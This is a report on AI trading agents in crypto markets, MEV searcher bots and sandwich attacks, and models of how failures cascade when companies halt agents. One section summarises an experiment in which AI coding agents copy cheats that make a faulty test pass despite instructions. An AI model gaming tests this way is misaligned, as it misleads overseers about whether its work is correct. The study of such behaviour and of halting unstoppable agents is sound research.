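| tee_hee_he | The program in the TEE, for seven days | On servers reached through OpenRouter | By design, nobody for seven days | Nothing on record | Its developers, OpenRouter or, for its posts, X |

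The boom showed that agents can hold and move money without a bank. Truth Terminal's wallet received $50,000 without anyone opening a customer account, and Freysa's model paid out almost as much by calling a function. For a week, tee_hee_he had a wallet that its developers couldn't spend from.

The table also supports the other reading, that most of these agents depended on hosted models, social media accounts and their founders. Even tee_hee_he, the most independent of the six, would have stopped posting if X had suspended its account. The two readings are compatible because these agents could operate without a bank but still needed a model, a machine and an audience.

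Some of this dependence was a choice, since Ayrey's model had open weights and people can host Eliza agents themselves. But an agent funded by a popular token needs publicity, so it depends on a large platform and usually on a founder whom buyers trust. An agent that quietly trades its owner's money doesn't need a large platform or a trusted founder.

The boom is therefore poor evidence about agents that avoid attention. Yu and colleagues left self-hosted trading bots such as Hummingbot and Freqtrade out of their sample. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, with figures updated to September 2026) reports 441 projects combining AI and blockchains that had public code but no token. Developers had worked on 266 of them within the previous 180 days.

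### Large market values and small treasuries

A token's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. It doesn't measure how much money an agent has or how much trade it does, and a small sale can change the value a lot.

Suppose there are 100 million tokens priced at $1 each, and people trade them through a smart contract that holds one million tokens and $1 million. Many such contracts set the price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. If someone sells the contract 100,000 tokens, it pays out about $90,900 and the price falls to about 83 cents. A sale of less than $100,000 has then reduced the market value of all the tokens by about $17 million.

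The agents' own funds were far smaller than their tokens' market values. The peak value of ai16z's token was 118 times the peak value of its treasury, the pool of assets the project managed. Axelrod, a trading agent on Virtuals, had a token worth $22.7 million, about 10,000 times its treasury's peak of $2,244. Yu and colleagues put the comparable ratio below 1 for large financial applications on blockchains. The funds they could trace to aixbt came to $3,393 by 30 November 2025, less than a cent for each of its token's 421,080 holders.

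Even a treasury's size doesn't show how much an agent trades. Of the ten projects Yu and colleagues chose as representative, only three actively traded with pooled money. Five gave investment advice or simulated trades, and two put money into slower-moving investments such as lending pools. One of the three traders was Alpha Arena, a contest in which AI models traded with $42,400 of the organiser's money.

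### The crash and what remains

Yu and colleagues list ten agents with observable trading on Eliza and Virtuals, and seven of their tokens peaked between 26 December 2024 and 14 January 2025. Agent tokens then fell by an average of 93 percent. SOL, the native coin of Solana, where many of the tokens traded, fell 54 percent from peak to trough over the whole period.

Holders of 11 Solana-based tokens were once ahead by at least $2.4 billion, mostly on paper. By the end of February 2026, the 925,323 wallets in the study were down a combined $191.7 million. The top 1 percent of profitable wallets accounted for 81.4 percent of those wallets' gains, or $1.81 billion.

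Virtuals is the largest surviving project discussed here. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) puts the value of Virtuals' main token at $500 million to $800 million in May 2026. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives $409 million, about 90 percent of the total for the 13 projects it compared. Most tokens for individual applications were worth less than $1 million.

Shen and colleagues counted 979 tokens worth $16.03 billion on 1 September 2026, but about three-quarters of that value belonged to infrastructure, such as the blockchain NEAR and the computing network Bittensor. The median token was worth $234,397. The researchers also followed 275 tokens from April 2025, when the first crash was well under way. Seventeen months later, 80 no longer traded and the group had lost another 36.4 percent of its value. The few trading agents in a smaller group of prominent projects had kept a median of 9 percent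 of their value.

### Did agents set off each other's sales?

No study has tested whether agents drove the fall by reacting to one another. Human speculators are the more likely cause, because the agents had little to sell. If ai16z's agent had sold its whole treasury at the peak, it would have raised at most $23 million. One wallet made $158.2 million from ai16z's token, nearly seven times as much. That wallet could belong to a program, but it wasn't the agent's treasury.

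The timing supports the same conclusion. Nearly all the agents' treasuries peaked after their tokens did, often by days or weeks. Yu and colleagues infer that investors moved money into the treasuries only after speculation had peaked. If so, the agents had less to trade with when prices turned than they did afterwards.

Yu and colleagues also take the clustered peaks as confirmation of crowded trades, in which many traders hold the same position and lose together when it reverses. The peaks suggest that buyers of agent tokens bought and sold at the same times. They are weaker evidence of how the agents traded, because the price of an agent's token depends on what its holders do, and the agent may be trading something else.

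Some agent projects were financially linked. Aiccelerate DAO's treasury held bAInance Labs' token, and bAInance's treasury held kotopia's. A fall in kotopia's token would have reduced the value of bAInance's treasury. If that had lowered the price of bAInance's token, Aiccelerate would have lost money too. But Aiccelerate's treasury never exceeded $171,956, and token prices were only weakly related to treasury values, so losses probably didn't spread far this way.

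The way Virtuals prices its tokens was probably a stronger link. Buyers need its main token, VIRTUAL, to buy any agent's token on the platform. Suppose an agent's token costs two VIRTUAL and one VIRTUAL costs $4, so the agent's token is worth $8. If VIRTUAL falls to $2, the agent's token falls to $4 even if none of its holders sells. People who owned other agents' tokens would lose money at the same time and might sell. A cascade can spread this way through thousands of agents' tokens without any agent making a trade.

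Small automated sales may also have made the fall steeper, since a modest sale can move the price a lot in a thin market. Blockchain records can show that two wallets sold within seconds of each other, but not whether a model or a person decided to sell. Yu and colleagues suggest that agents publish signed logs linking each decision to the trade that followed. With such logs from enough agents, researchers could check whether one agent's sale regularly came before another's decision to sell.

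## Trading bots that compete over blockchain transactions

Programs much simpler than AI agents have traded against each other on public blockchains for years. The snipers that wiped out a generation of Spore.fun's agents were bots of this kind. Many such bots look for maximal extractable value (MEV), the profit from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. A bot that looks for MEV, or its operator, is called a searcher.

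Searchers deal in far larger sums than AI agents do. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) found in *No Place to Hide* that one technique earned searchers on Solana $345 million in three years, or about $315,000 a day. AI agents probably spend about $4,000 a day through x402. Anyone can become a searcher, their bots trade without asking a person, and no company runs the whole market. Several organisations have tried to curb parts of it, and their attempts provide some evidence of how hard it is to stop.

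### One arbitrage, from price gap to validator

The most common way to earn MEV is arbitrage, buying something at a low price in one place and selling it at a higher price in another. Suppose two smart contracts, pool A and pool B, each hold 1,000 ether and $2 million, so ether costs $2,000 in both. Each sets its price by keeping the product of its two amounts constant, like the token contract in the previous section. A trader buys 20 ether from pool B for $40,816. Pool B now has less ether and more money, so its price rises to $2,082, while the price in pool A is still $2,000.

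1. A searcher's bot notices the gap. It calculates that it can buy 10 ether from pool A for $20,202 and sell them to pool B for $20,614, a gain of $412 before the pools' trading fees. A larger trade would earn less, because ten ether are enough to bring both prices to $2,041.
2. The bot puts the purchase and the sale into one transaction, which either completes in full or has no effect. It therefore can't end up holding ether that it failed to sell.
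3. The bot sends the transaction to a block builder, a specialist that assembles transactions into a block, and offers it $370. A rival bot has seen the same gap and offers $350. The builder takes the higher offer and drops the other one, which costs the rival nothing.
4. The builder expects another $130 from the rest of the block, so the whole block is worth $500 to it. It offers $480 to the validator whose turn it is to add a block.
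5. A relay, an intermediary that both sides trust, checks the block and shows the validator only a summary and the offer. The validator signs the summary with the highest offer, and the relay then reveals the full block. If the validator could see the contents first, it could copy the arbitrage and keep the whole gain.

The validator ends up with $480, the builder with $20 and the searcher with $42, less the network fee. These amounts are invented, but *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this route and reports that over 92.5 percent of Ethereum's blocks took it as of December 2025.

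Searchers keep more when they have less competition. *Solana MEV Report* (Lostin, 2025), written for the infrastructure company Helius, describes a buyer who spent $8.9 million on a joke token in one transaction in January 2024. Only a few million dollars' worth of the token was for sale on the blockchain, so its price briefly jumped from 20 cents to $3. A searcher bought tokens for $72,368 in a pool where the price had not yet risen and sold them for $1,958,733. It paid a tip of $91,621, about 5 percent of the gain. Most arbitrages are much smaller. Solana had about 90 million that year, with an average profit of $1.58.

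Arbitrage also carries price changes from one market to another. In the example, the bot raised the price in pool A although no ordinary customer had bought anything there. If the trader had sold ether to pool B instead, a bot would have passed the fall in price on to pool A just as quickly. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* found that bots tended to complete more arbitrages on Base and on Optimism, a similar network, on days when ether became more volatile.

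### Sandwiches and liquidations

A **sandwich attack** is worse for the trader. A new Ethereum transaction normally waits in a public queue called the mempool, where searchers can read it before it takes effect. Because prices may move during the wait, traders set a limit on how bad a price they will accept.

Suppose the trader who wants 20 ether for $40,816 will accept as few as 19.6. A bot sees the order and buys 10 ether first, for $20,202, which pushes up the price. The trader then buys at the higher price and gets only 19.6 ether for the same money. The bot sells its 10 ether for $21,022, making $820 at the trader's expense.

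In a **liquidation**, the lending contract lets anyone repay part of a loan whose collateral has lost too much value and take some of the collateral at a discount. In one case Lostin describes, a searcher repaid $10.64 of a borrower's debt and made about five cents. Searchers often sell the collateral immediately, which can turn a falling price into a cascade like the one with the three indebted agents.

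Liquidations are rare in normal times and come in bursts when prices fall sharply, as in the crash of October 2025. *There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Torres, 2026) counted 94,788 liquidations on Ethereum, Base and Optimism over 23 months, compared with 20.5 million arbitrages.

### Hundreds of failures for each success

Base and Optimism have no public queue of pending transactions, so a searcher normally sees a trade only after it has gone through. By then, a faster bot may have closed the price gap. Searchers therefore send transactions that check prices when they run and trade only if there is a gap. Most end without a trade, but fees are so low that the profit from a few successes can cover the rest.

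Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* examines one successful arbitrage on Base, which gained 12 cents and cost 2 cents in fees. The same bot made about 350 failed attempts for each success. Together, these transactions used about 132 million units of gas, the measure of computing work on these networks, while a simple arbitrage needs only about 200,000. Flashbots has an interest in the problem because it develops auctions for MEV and recommends them as the remedy. However, independent researchers have found the same pattern.

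In the first three months of 2025, bots doing this kind of arbitrage used 51 percent of all gas on Base and 55 percent on Optimism, according to *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*. They paid only 23 percent of the fees on Base and 17 percent on Optimism. On Arbitrum, where a minimum fee made failed attempts more expensive, they used about 7 percent of gas.

Pahari and colleagues measured the waste differently, by counting transactions whose only effect on the blockchain was the payment of their own fees. Between September 2023 and July 2025, these made up 37 percent of transactions on Base, 24 percent on Optimism and 2.6 percent on Ethereum. Some came from phishing or from ordinary users whose trades had failed, but well over half of those on Base came from bots the researchers had identified as searchers.

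The failures also use up most bots' profits. Pahari and colleagues found that 82 percent of the bots on Base made money on their successful transactions, but 28 percent did after subtracting the cost of failed ones. The arbitrage bots that never worked out their trades in advance lost a combined 28 ether. A group of 673 bots, out of almost 11,000, worked out some of their trades in advance and made nearly four-fifths of the total profit.

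These counts treat each contract as a separate bot, although one operator may use many contracts. Flashbots traced the profits and found that two operators were behind more than 80 percent of the spam on Base in early 2025.

### How few companies stand in the middle

Block building is concentrated too. In late 2022 no builder had more than 20 percent of the Ethereum market, but by September 2024 two builders, Titan and Beaverbuild, together had 87.7 percent. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (Sarenche and Liu, 2026) reports that Titan alone built around half of Ethereum's blocks in May 2026. It also cites a finding that eleven searchers accounted for over 80 percent of the identified arbitrage between Ethereum and ordinary crypto exchanges.

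Searchers prefer a builder that wins often, because a losing builder's block is not added to the blockchain. Their transactions then help that builder outbid the others. Zhang and colleagues found 75 streams of transactions that went mainly to a few chosen builders and provided 71 percent of builders' revenue from trading. Exclusive deals helped the leading builders get ahead, but by the end of the study they could keep their market share without a steady income from those deals.

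BNB Smart Chain, a network linked to the exchange Binance, is even less open. Only approved builders may take part, and they deal directly with about 40 validators. *MEV in Binance Builder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two builders, 48Club and Blockrazor, produced over 87 percent of the blocks. Until late May 2025, most of the observed arbitrage came from independent searchers. Builders then began running their own arbitrage bots on a large scale and took over opportunities that searchers had previously captured. They could do this without banning searchers, because a builder decides what goes into its block and can add its own trade at the last moment.

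If Titan refused to deal with a searcher, the searcher would miss about half of Ethereum's blocks but could still compete for the rest. On BNB Smart Chain, if two builders refused, the searcher could compete for only about one block in eight.

### Jito closes its queue

Solana has no public queue either, but for a time the company Jito Labs added one. Validators that ran Jito's software received their transactions through a relay that held each one for up to 200 milliseconds. Searchers could subscribe to see the transactions while the relay held them, and many used the information for sandwich attacks.

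Jito's terms of service had long banned the practice, but the ban had little effect. The company also tried to filter out the attacks, but said this had become "a cat-and-mouse game with MEV searchers". On 8 March 2024 it announced that the queue would go offline within hours, according to CoinDesk's *Solana Client Developer Jito Ends 'Mempool' Function* (2024).

Sandwich attacks peaked at 125,169 a day just before the closure, then dropped abruptly but didn't stop. The table gives averages from Heimbach and colleagues for the periods before and after the closure, and for later attempts to punish validators that had let attackers in. The last column covers validators whose blocks contained at least 1.5 times as many attacks as expected from their share of blocks.

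| Period | What had changed | Attacks per day | Spread over several blocks | In blocks of suspect validators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to March 2024 | Jito's queue was open | 9,000 | 39% | 50% |
| March to June 2024 | Jito had closed the queue | 28,000 | 13% | 7% |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | The Solana Foundation had removed validators from its support programme | 46,000 | 15% | 16% |
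| February to October 2025 | Marinade, a large investment pool, had blocked validators | 26,000 | 79% | 9% |
| October 2025 to June 2026 | Jito's own investment pool had dropped more validators | 20,000 | 96% | 2% |

The average for the first period is low because attacks didn't rise sharply until early 2024. Even so, more than 90% of the 28 million attacks in the study came after the closure. There might have been many more if the queue had stayed open, because trading in joke tokens boomed on Solana in 2024.

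Some of the activity moved to private queues, which only chosen partners could use, whereas Jito's queue had been open to many searchers. Lostin reports that several validators received offers to join secret queues, with documents setting out their share of the profits. One operator, DeezNode, ran a private queue and a sandwich bot. In the 30 days from 7 December 2024, the bot carried out 1.55 million attacks and made $13.4 million. In an internal analysis, Jito attributed nearly half of all sandwich attacks on Solana to this one program.

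When the investment pools withdrew money from suspect validators, the attackers changed their methods again. They had usually placed one trade immediately before the victim's and one immediately after, which is easiest with a validator's help. By the last period, they were spreading nearly all attacks over several blocks, often produced by different validators. The leak now seems to come from the apps people use to trade. Users of one trading site, Axiom, made up 41 percent of victims in the second quarter of 2025 and at least 37 percent in each quarter after that. This was at least 13 times the site's share of trades, even though Axiom had turned on a form of protection for almost all of the affected transactions. Part of the excess may arise because its users buy thinly traded tokens, which are easier to attack.

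### Private channels on Ethereum

Many people on Ethereum now hide their trades from searchers by sending them to builders through private channels. Mancino and Rezzoli (2025), in *Sandwiched and Silent*, found that the share of transactions that never appeared in the public queue rose from 32 percent in November 2024 to 50 percent in February 2025. Within 60 days of their first sandwich attack, 37 percent of users switched to a private channel.

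The channels do protect people. In November and December 2024, they carried about a third of all transactions but had only 2.4 percent of the confirmed sandwich attacks. That was still 2,932 attacks, and one bot carried out about 65 percent of them.

Heimbach and colleagues later traced 30,607 attacks on private transactions over three years to seven bots, which probably all belong to one operator. Some private channels show details of a trade to searchers, who bid to trade immediately after it and share the gain with the user. These channels reject bids to trade ahead of the user, but a searcher could still use the details to attack through another route. Two of the channels hide different details, so a bot that watches both can match their records and fill in the missing details. The researchers consider this a plausible explanation for many of the attacks but couldn't prove that the operator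 did it.

### When relays refused sanctioned addresses

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that mix users' coins to hide where they came from. Flashbots, which ran the largest relay, then refused blocks containing transactions with the sanctioned addresses, and so did several other relays and builders. By November, relays with this policy were delivering roughly three-quarters of Ethereum's blocks. Mancino and Rezzoli cite measurements showing signs of censorship in blocks from the builder system, compared with blocks that validators built themselves.

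The refusals delayed these transactions but didn't stop them. If three-quarters of blocks exclude a transaction, it waits for four blocks on average, or 48 seconds instead of 12. Even if 99 percent excluded it, the average wait would be 20 minutes. People used Tornado Cash less after the sanctions, more likely because they feared prosecution than because of the extra wait. The share of blocks from censoring relays later fell as validators connected to other relays, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

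A wait of 48 seconds would hardly matter to the bookseller's agent, but it would put a searcher out of business, since a rival would take every price gap first. Builders could therefore seriously harm a searcher without blocking it completely, as long as they could recognise it. The operator of the seven Ethereum bots would have been difficult to recognise because it replaced one bot with the next, often within a week.

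### When Base changed its fees and rules

Coinbase changed Base's capacity, timing and prices, although it could simply have excluded the bots it recognised. After an upgrade in March 2024 made Base much cheaper to run, Coinbase repeatedly raised the amount of gas each block could hold. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* found that the gas used by spam grew 122-fold by April 2025, while all other use grew about 11-fold.

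In June 2025 Coinbase reduced capacity by cutting the gas target for each block from 70 million units to 50 million. Over the next 30 days, spam used 34 percent less gas, but other transactions also used 24 percent less.

**Faster ordering.** In July 2025 Base began dividing each two-second block into 200-millisecond parts, with little room for transactions in the early parts. This made it harder for bots to run transactions that search dozens of pools for a price gap. Wu and Öz found in *To Wait or To Probe* that such bots fell from 63 to 25 percent of active searchers within weeks. But each remaining bot sent about four times as many transactions, so the number of failed attempts stayed almost the same. The attempts were smaller, and their share of the network's gas eventually fell to about 15 percent, from between a third and a half.

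Coinbase introduced a minimum gas price in December 2025 and raised it in steps until February 2026. By Category Labs' count, spam fell from about 26 percent of gas to less than 9 percent, while other use held steady or grew. The minimum is still very low. A reader of Wu and Öz's post calculated that a USDC transfer would cost about 0.04 cents at that price, which is negligible even for a ten-cent payment.

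The higher fee worked best because it cost bots more the more often they failed. Bots that made many attempts for little gain left, and those that found valuable price gaps stayed. The fee didn't end the competition, though. Wu and Öz counted 21.4 million successful arbitrages and 986 million failed attempts on Base from June 2025 to February 2026.

Rules about who can see and order transactions can almost eliminate sandwich attacks, a kind of MEV. Heimbach and colleagues found no persistent sandwich attackers on Arbitrum or on Monad, a newer network, and only 1,889 attacks on Base in three years. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) also found that the attacks were rare and usually lost money on similar networks with private queues. But a rule may work less well than its designers believe. Tron, another blockchain, processes transactions in order of arrival,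 which its designers say prevents about 98 percent of front-running. Twelve bots there still carried out 38,567 sandwich attacks, probably by getting their transactions to the validator faster than their victims did.

Coinbase could stop searchers on Base by halting the whole network, but no single company could do the same on Ethereum or Solana. Intermediary companies have made some techniques less profitable or driven them into private channels, but searchers have continued to find other techniques.

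### What carries over to AI agents

AI agents that trade tokens would enter the same kind of market. They wouldn't need permission, and a sudden opportunity could attract many of them at once. When two new tokens began trading on Base in September 2025, 504 bots that search for price gaps by trial and error were active over the next four weeks. Wu and Öz found that 464 of them were active only in that period. A count of trading agents on a quiet day could therefore be a poor guide to how many would be active in a crisis.

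Agents would also depend on the same intermediaries. Validators with 92 percent of Solana's stake were running Jito's software by early 2025, so a change by Jito can affect nearly every trader there. Searchers also gain from placing their machines close to those that order transactions, often in rented data-centre space. An agent on a home computer would be harder to cut off, but it would lose many races because it would be slower.

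Existing bots could exploit agents that trade in predictable patterns. On Base, three wallets sold similar amounts of ether for various tokens roughly every two minutes, more than 230 times in all. A bot predicted these trades and placed its own before and after them, without seeing any of the orders in advance. An agent that trades on a fixed schedule would be just as easy to predict, however well its owner had hidden it from companies.

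Unlike AI agents, searchers' bots mostly run fixed code for one narrow task. On average, each version of one bot on Optimism sent exactly the same instructions more than seven million times. When conditions changed, operators usually had to deploy new code. An AI agent might be able to change its own strategy, so it could adapt faster than these bots have.

A language model would be a handicap in the race itself. Hegghammer's home machine generates only about ten tokens in 200 milliseconds, barely a short phrase. Failed attempts would also cost too much. If an agent read 10,000 tokens before each attempt, the 350 failures behind that 12-cent arbitrage would cost more than $10 at Moonshot's price for Kimi K3.

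Searchers' success shows that machines can keep trading tokens without a company in charge. It is only weak evidence about whether they could keep selling translations, because translation jobs, unlike arbitrage, require trust.

The most practical role for an AI agent is to write a searcher's code and adjust it occasionally. The bot can run without a model. If a model provider cut off the agent during a crisis, the bot would keep trading on its last instructions.

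## How large the remainder must be to keep a cascade going

If companies cut off every agent they can during a crisis, searchers' bots and some self-hosted agents will carry on. The harm this remainder does depends on its size and on how the crisis spreads. Two simple models give a sense of the sizes involved, one for failures that pass from agent to agent and one for forced sales that push down a price. Both use invented numbers, so they can't predict a real crisis.

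### Failures that spread by contact

Suppose each agent that fails sets off R others, which it reaches at random. Failing could mean missing a payment, or believing a false report and passing it on. If R is 3, one failure leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27. Companies then halt most of the agents, and a share u stays active. A failing agent still tries to reach as many others, but only the active ones can react. The cascade therefore keeps growing only if

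R × u > 1

If one agent in ten stays active, u is 0.1. When R is 3, R × u is 0.3, and a hundred failures at the time of the halt lead to about 43 more before the cascade dies out. When R is 15, R × u is 1.5, and the hundred failures lead to 150 more, then another 225, and so on until the cascade starts to run out of agents that haven't failed. To keep a cascade going, the remainder must be more than a third of all agents when R is 3, but only more than a fifteenth when R is 15.

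Self-hosted agents may not contact others at random. They might prefer partners that no company can cut off, because those partners are more likely to finish a job. If R = 3 and half of an unhaltable agent's contacts are with other unhaltable agents, it spreads the cascade to an average of 1.5 agents that the halt can't stop. Because that is more than one, the cascade can continue even if only one agent in a thousand is unhaltable.

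*Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios* (Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues, 2012) gives the general rule for banks of different types. Each entry in a matrix is the average number of banks of one type that fail when one bank of the same or another type fails. A cascade keeps spreading only if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the growth factor from one round of failures to the next, is above 1. After a halt, the only entry left is the average number of unhaltable agents that one unhaltable agent sets off, which is 1.5 in this example.

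A cascade can pass this test and still do little damage. If a thousand out of a million agents cannot be halted, the cascade can reach at most a thousand more agents after the halt, and those agents may own very little.

### What research on bank failures adds

Real failures depend on how much each participant can lose. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025) reviews models in which a bank fails when its losses exceed its capital. Suppose a bank has $5 million of capital and has lent $20 million. If it lent equally to two borrowers, one default would cost it $10 million and it would fail. If it lent equally to ten, one default would cost it $2 million and it would survive. More connections therefore give failures more ways to spread at first, but eventually make each loss too small to cause another failure.

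The bookseller's agent is safe in the same way, because it risks only ten cents at a time with each translator.

When researchers put data on real loans between banks into such models, they usually find little contagion. Caccioli writes that regulators still worry because lenders lose money when a borrower merely looks likely to default, and because several kinds of contagion can operate at once. In a study of Austrian banks, neither unpaid loans nor falling asset prices caused large cascades alone, but together they could make the system unstable if the banks' investments were similar enough. As a simple illustration, if each failing agent sets off an average of 0.6 others through copied behaviour and another 0.6 through prices, neither route could sustain a cascade alone, but the combined 1.2 could.

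### An experiment on agents that copy each other

Bad behaviour, unlike unpaid loans, can spread among agents that don't lend to each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether AI agents copy cheating. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests had a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code that gave the faulty test's wrong answer.

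Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session of a model as one agent. Most used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In small teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier code and see whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

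Another experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours but was not told whether the check had accepted it. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

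The gap between 44 and 2 percent probably overstates the effect of copying. The planted cheater's six neighbours were at most 3 percent of the agents that could choose, so much of the early cheating must have begun independently. In a separate test, seeing six honest teammates fail led 14 percent of agents to cheat, and neighbours in a network may have shared that experience. Stronger evidence of copying comes from tests in which Vaid controlled what agents saw. In one, adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent.

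In the contact model, halting 90 percent of agents at random would leave each agent with an average of 0.6 active neighbours out of six, too few to keep the copying going. But if all the agents read the same record, one cheat can reach the whole team. R therefore depends heavily on whether agents get their information from a few partners or from a common source.

Whatever agents wrote before a halt also remains after it. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. An agent that companies have switched off could likewise keep influencing others through old messages on a relay or a public board.

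Warnings can lower R even among agents that nobody can switch off. In one test, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one honest agent's warning and 2 after two warnings. In the large networks, warnings held cheating to 12 percent instead of 30 percent. *Mind Viruses* (2026) also found that ideas that spread between agents through ordinary messages failed to spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about them. But warnings against cheating were much less effective once the check had accepted a cheat, and 82 percent of agents still cheated in that case.

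These were programming problems with no money at stake, and the cheating didn't last. All 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule on their second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while two small open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, copied the cheat. Those families are the most common on the exposed home machines described earlier, so self-hosted agents may be more prone to copying than the best rented ones.

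### Forced selling that spreads through prices

A fall in price can affect agents that have never been in contact. Suppose each dollar of forced selling lowers the price enough to force another g dollars of selling. This number g is called the gain. The second round of selling then forces a third, and so on, so the total is the original amount multiplied by

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g)

With a gain of 0.9, the multiplier is 10, so a forced sale of $1 million leads to $10 million of selling in total. The three indebted agents in the earlier example turned a $6 fall into an $18 one. That is a multiplier of 3, so the gain was about 0.67.

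The gain is how far a dollar of selling moves the price, multiplied by how much further selling a given fall in price forces. A halt can change both. If it stops 90 percent of forced selling, the gain drops from 0.9 to 0.09 and the multiplier drops to 1.1. But the halt may also stop many agents that would have bought. Their orders add to the market's depth, which is the amount that traders are offering to buy and sell near the current price. If depth also falls to a tenth of its earlier level, each dollar of selling moves the price ten times as far, and the gain returns to 0.9.

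gain after the halt = gain before × share of forced selling left ÷ share of depth left

| Forced selling left | Depth left | Gain | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10% | 5% | 1.8 | No limit |

A halt can therefore make a small remainder matter more. Suppose an unhaltable agent has to sell $100,000 of a token, and before the halt this would lead to $1 million of selling. If the halt cuts both market depth and the forced selling triggered by a given price fall to a tenth, the agent's sale still leads to $1 million of selling, but each dollar sold moves the price ten times as far. The price then falls ten times as far as it would have without the halt.

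The model also assumes that halting an agent stops its forced sales, but a lender can sell a halted borrower's collateral anyway. A halt would then mainly stop voluntary trades, including purchases. If it removed a fifth of the market depth and none of the forced selling, a gain of 0.9 would rise above 1. The selling would continue until new buyers arrived or no more loans were due.

The halt's effect depends heavily on the initial gain. If the gain were 0.2, the same halt would raise it only to 0.25, and the multiplier from 1.25 to 1.33. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) notes that the comparable number for investment funds rises with the similarity of their holdings and with limits on their borrowing, but finds no clear reason for it to be close to 1.

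### The crash of 10 October 2025

The largest forced sell-off in crypto history mostly involved perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) explains how these contracts can force a sale. For example, a trader deposits $1,000 and takes a $10,000 position, which gains or loses ten times as much as the deposit alone would. A 10 percent fall in the coin's price would use up the deposit, so the exchange closes the position before that, after a fall of about 9 percent. This forced closure is called a liquidation.

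If the price falls 12 percent before the exchange can sell, the trader has lost $1,200 and the exchange is $200 short. The exchange covers such losses from an insurance fund. If the fund runs out, it closes the positions of traders who are winning, which is called autodeleveraging. One exchange, Hyperliquid, closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. Someone who owned coins and had bet on a fall as protection could lose that protection and so have a reason to sell the coins.

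The crash began at 20:50 UTC on a Friday, the same minute President Trump announced a 100 percent tariff on Chinese imports, according to Ved's *The Great De-Leveraging*, written for the data company Coin Metrics. Amberdata, another data company, asks why the cascade took more than five hours to start, but it dates the announcement to a 14:57 post that, according to Ved, only threatened retaliation.

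Amberdata counted $6.93 billion of liquidations in the next 40 minutes, including $3.21 billion in one minute, and $9.89 billion over 14 hours. Other totals differ widely: Ved gives just over $5 billion for the day, while PYMNTS's *Tariff Threat Triggers Record $19 Billion in Crypto Liquidations* cites the tracker CoinGlass for more than $19 billion, affecting 1.6 million traders. The counts probably cover different exchanges.

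Depth collapsed even without a trading halt, because market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, withdrew. Amberdata found that offers to buy bitcoin futures within half a percent of the price were down 65 percent on average during the 40 minutes, and down 99.7 percent at 21:27. Kaiko's *When October Surprise Meets Crypto Liquidity Drought* (2025) also describes order books on several exchanges that looked empty for minutes, though some offers remained much further from the price. The model's fall in depth to a tenth is therefore realistic for a few minutes but too severe for the whole cascade.

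### How high the gain was

Hyperliquid publishes every trade, so Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, could measure the gain there with the same formula. The gain was 0.03 the day before, peaked at about 0.2 in the first half hour, then fell. A gain of 0.2 turns $1 million of forced selling into only $1.25 million. This evidence suggests that the tariff news and the large number of traders close to liquidation caused most of the damage, and that repeated rounds of selling added relatively little.

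A second calculation gives a similar result. Traders' forced sales on Hyperliquid's order book came to $644 million in the first half hour and $733 million in all, a multiplier of 1.14. This figure is easier to doubt because it counts all sales in the first half hour as the initial shock, although early sales in that period may well have caused later ones.

Both figures also leave out the effects of one exchange on another. A sale on Hyperliquid could lower the price on Binance and force sales there, which could then lower the price on Hyperliquid. Garcia Seuma says the gain across the whole market could have been higher. Hyperliquid also has a backstop, a pool of money that takes over failing positions directly. It absorbed 63 percent of the forced selling and kept it off the order book. An exchange without a backstop would probably have a higher gain.

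In the measurements, the model's two effects nearly cancelled out late that evening. Each dollar of forced selling moved the price about 24 times as far as it had the day before, but a given fall forced only about a twenty-third as much selling, because exchanges had already closed most of the vulnerable positions. The gain was therefore 0.032, almost the same as the day before. A halt that left a twenty-third of the forced selling in such a thin market would have had the same effect on the gain.

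Garcia Seuma also found, using data from around seven crashes since 2022, that the gain before a fall in price didn't predict how much the fall would grow. The formula is therefore useful for working out what a halt might change, but not for forecasting which shocks will turn into a crisis.

### What kept running

Several trading systems kept running during the crash without anyone intervening. The Defiant's *DeFi Withstands Stress Test as Market Mayhem Wipes Out Nearly $20B* (2025) quotes the founder of Aave, the largest set of lending contracts, as saying that it automatically liquidated $180 million of collateral in an hour. Hyperliquid and the lenders Morpho and Spark also reported that they had kept working. Ved adds that the main blockchains kept producing blocks normally. Switching off AI agents would not have stopped these liquidations.

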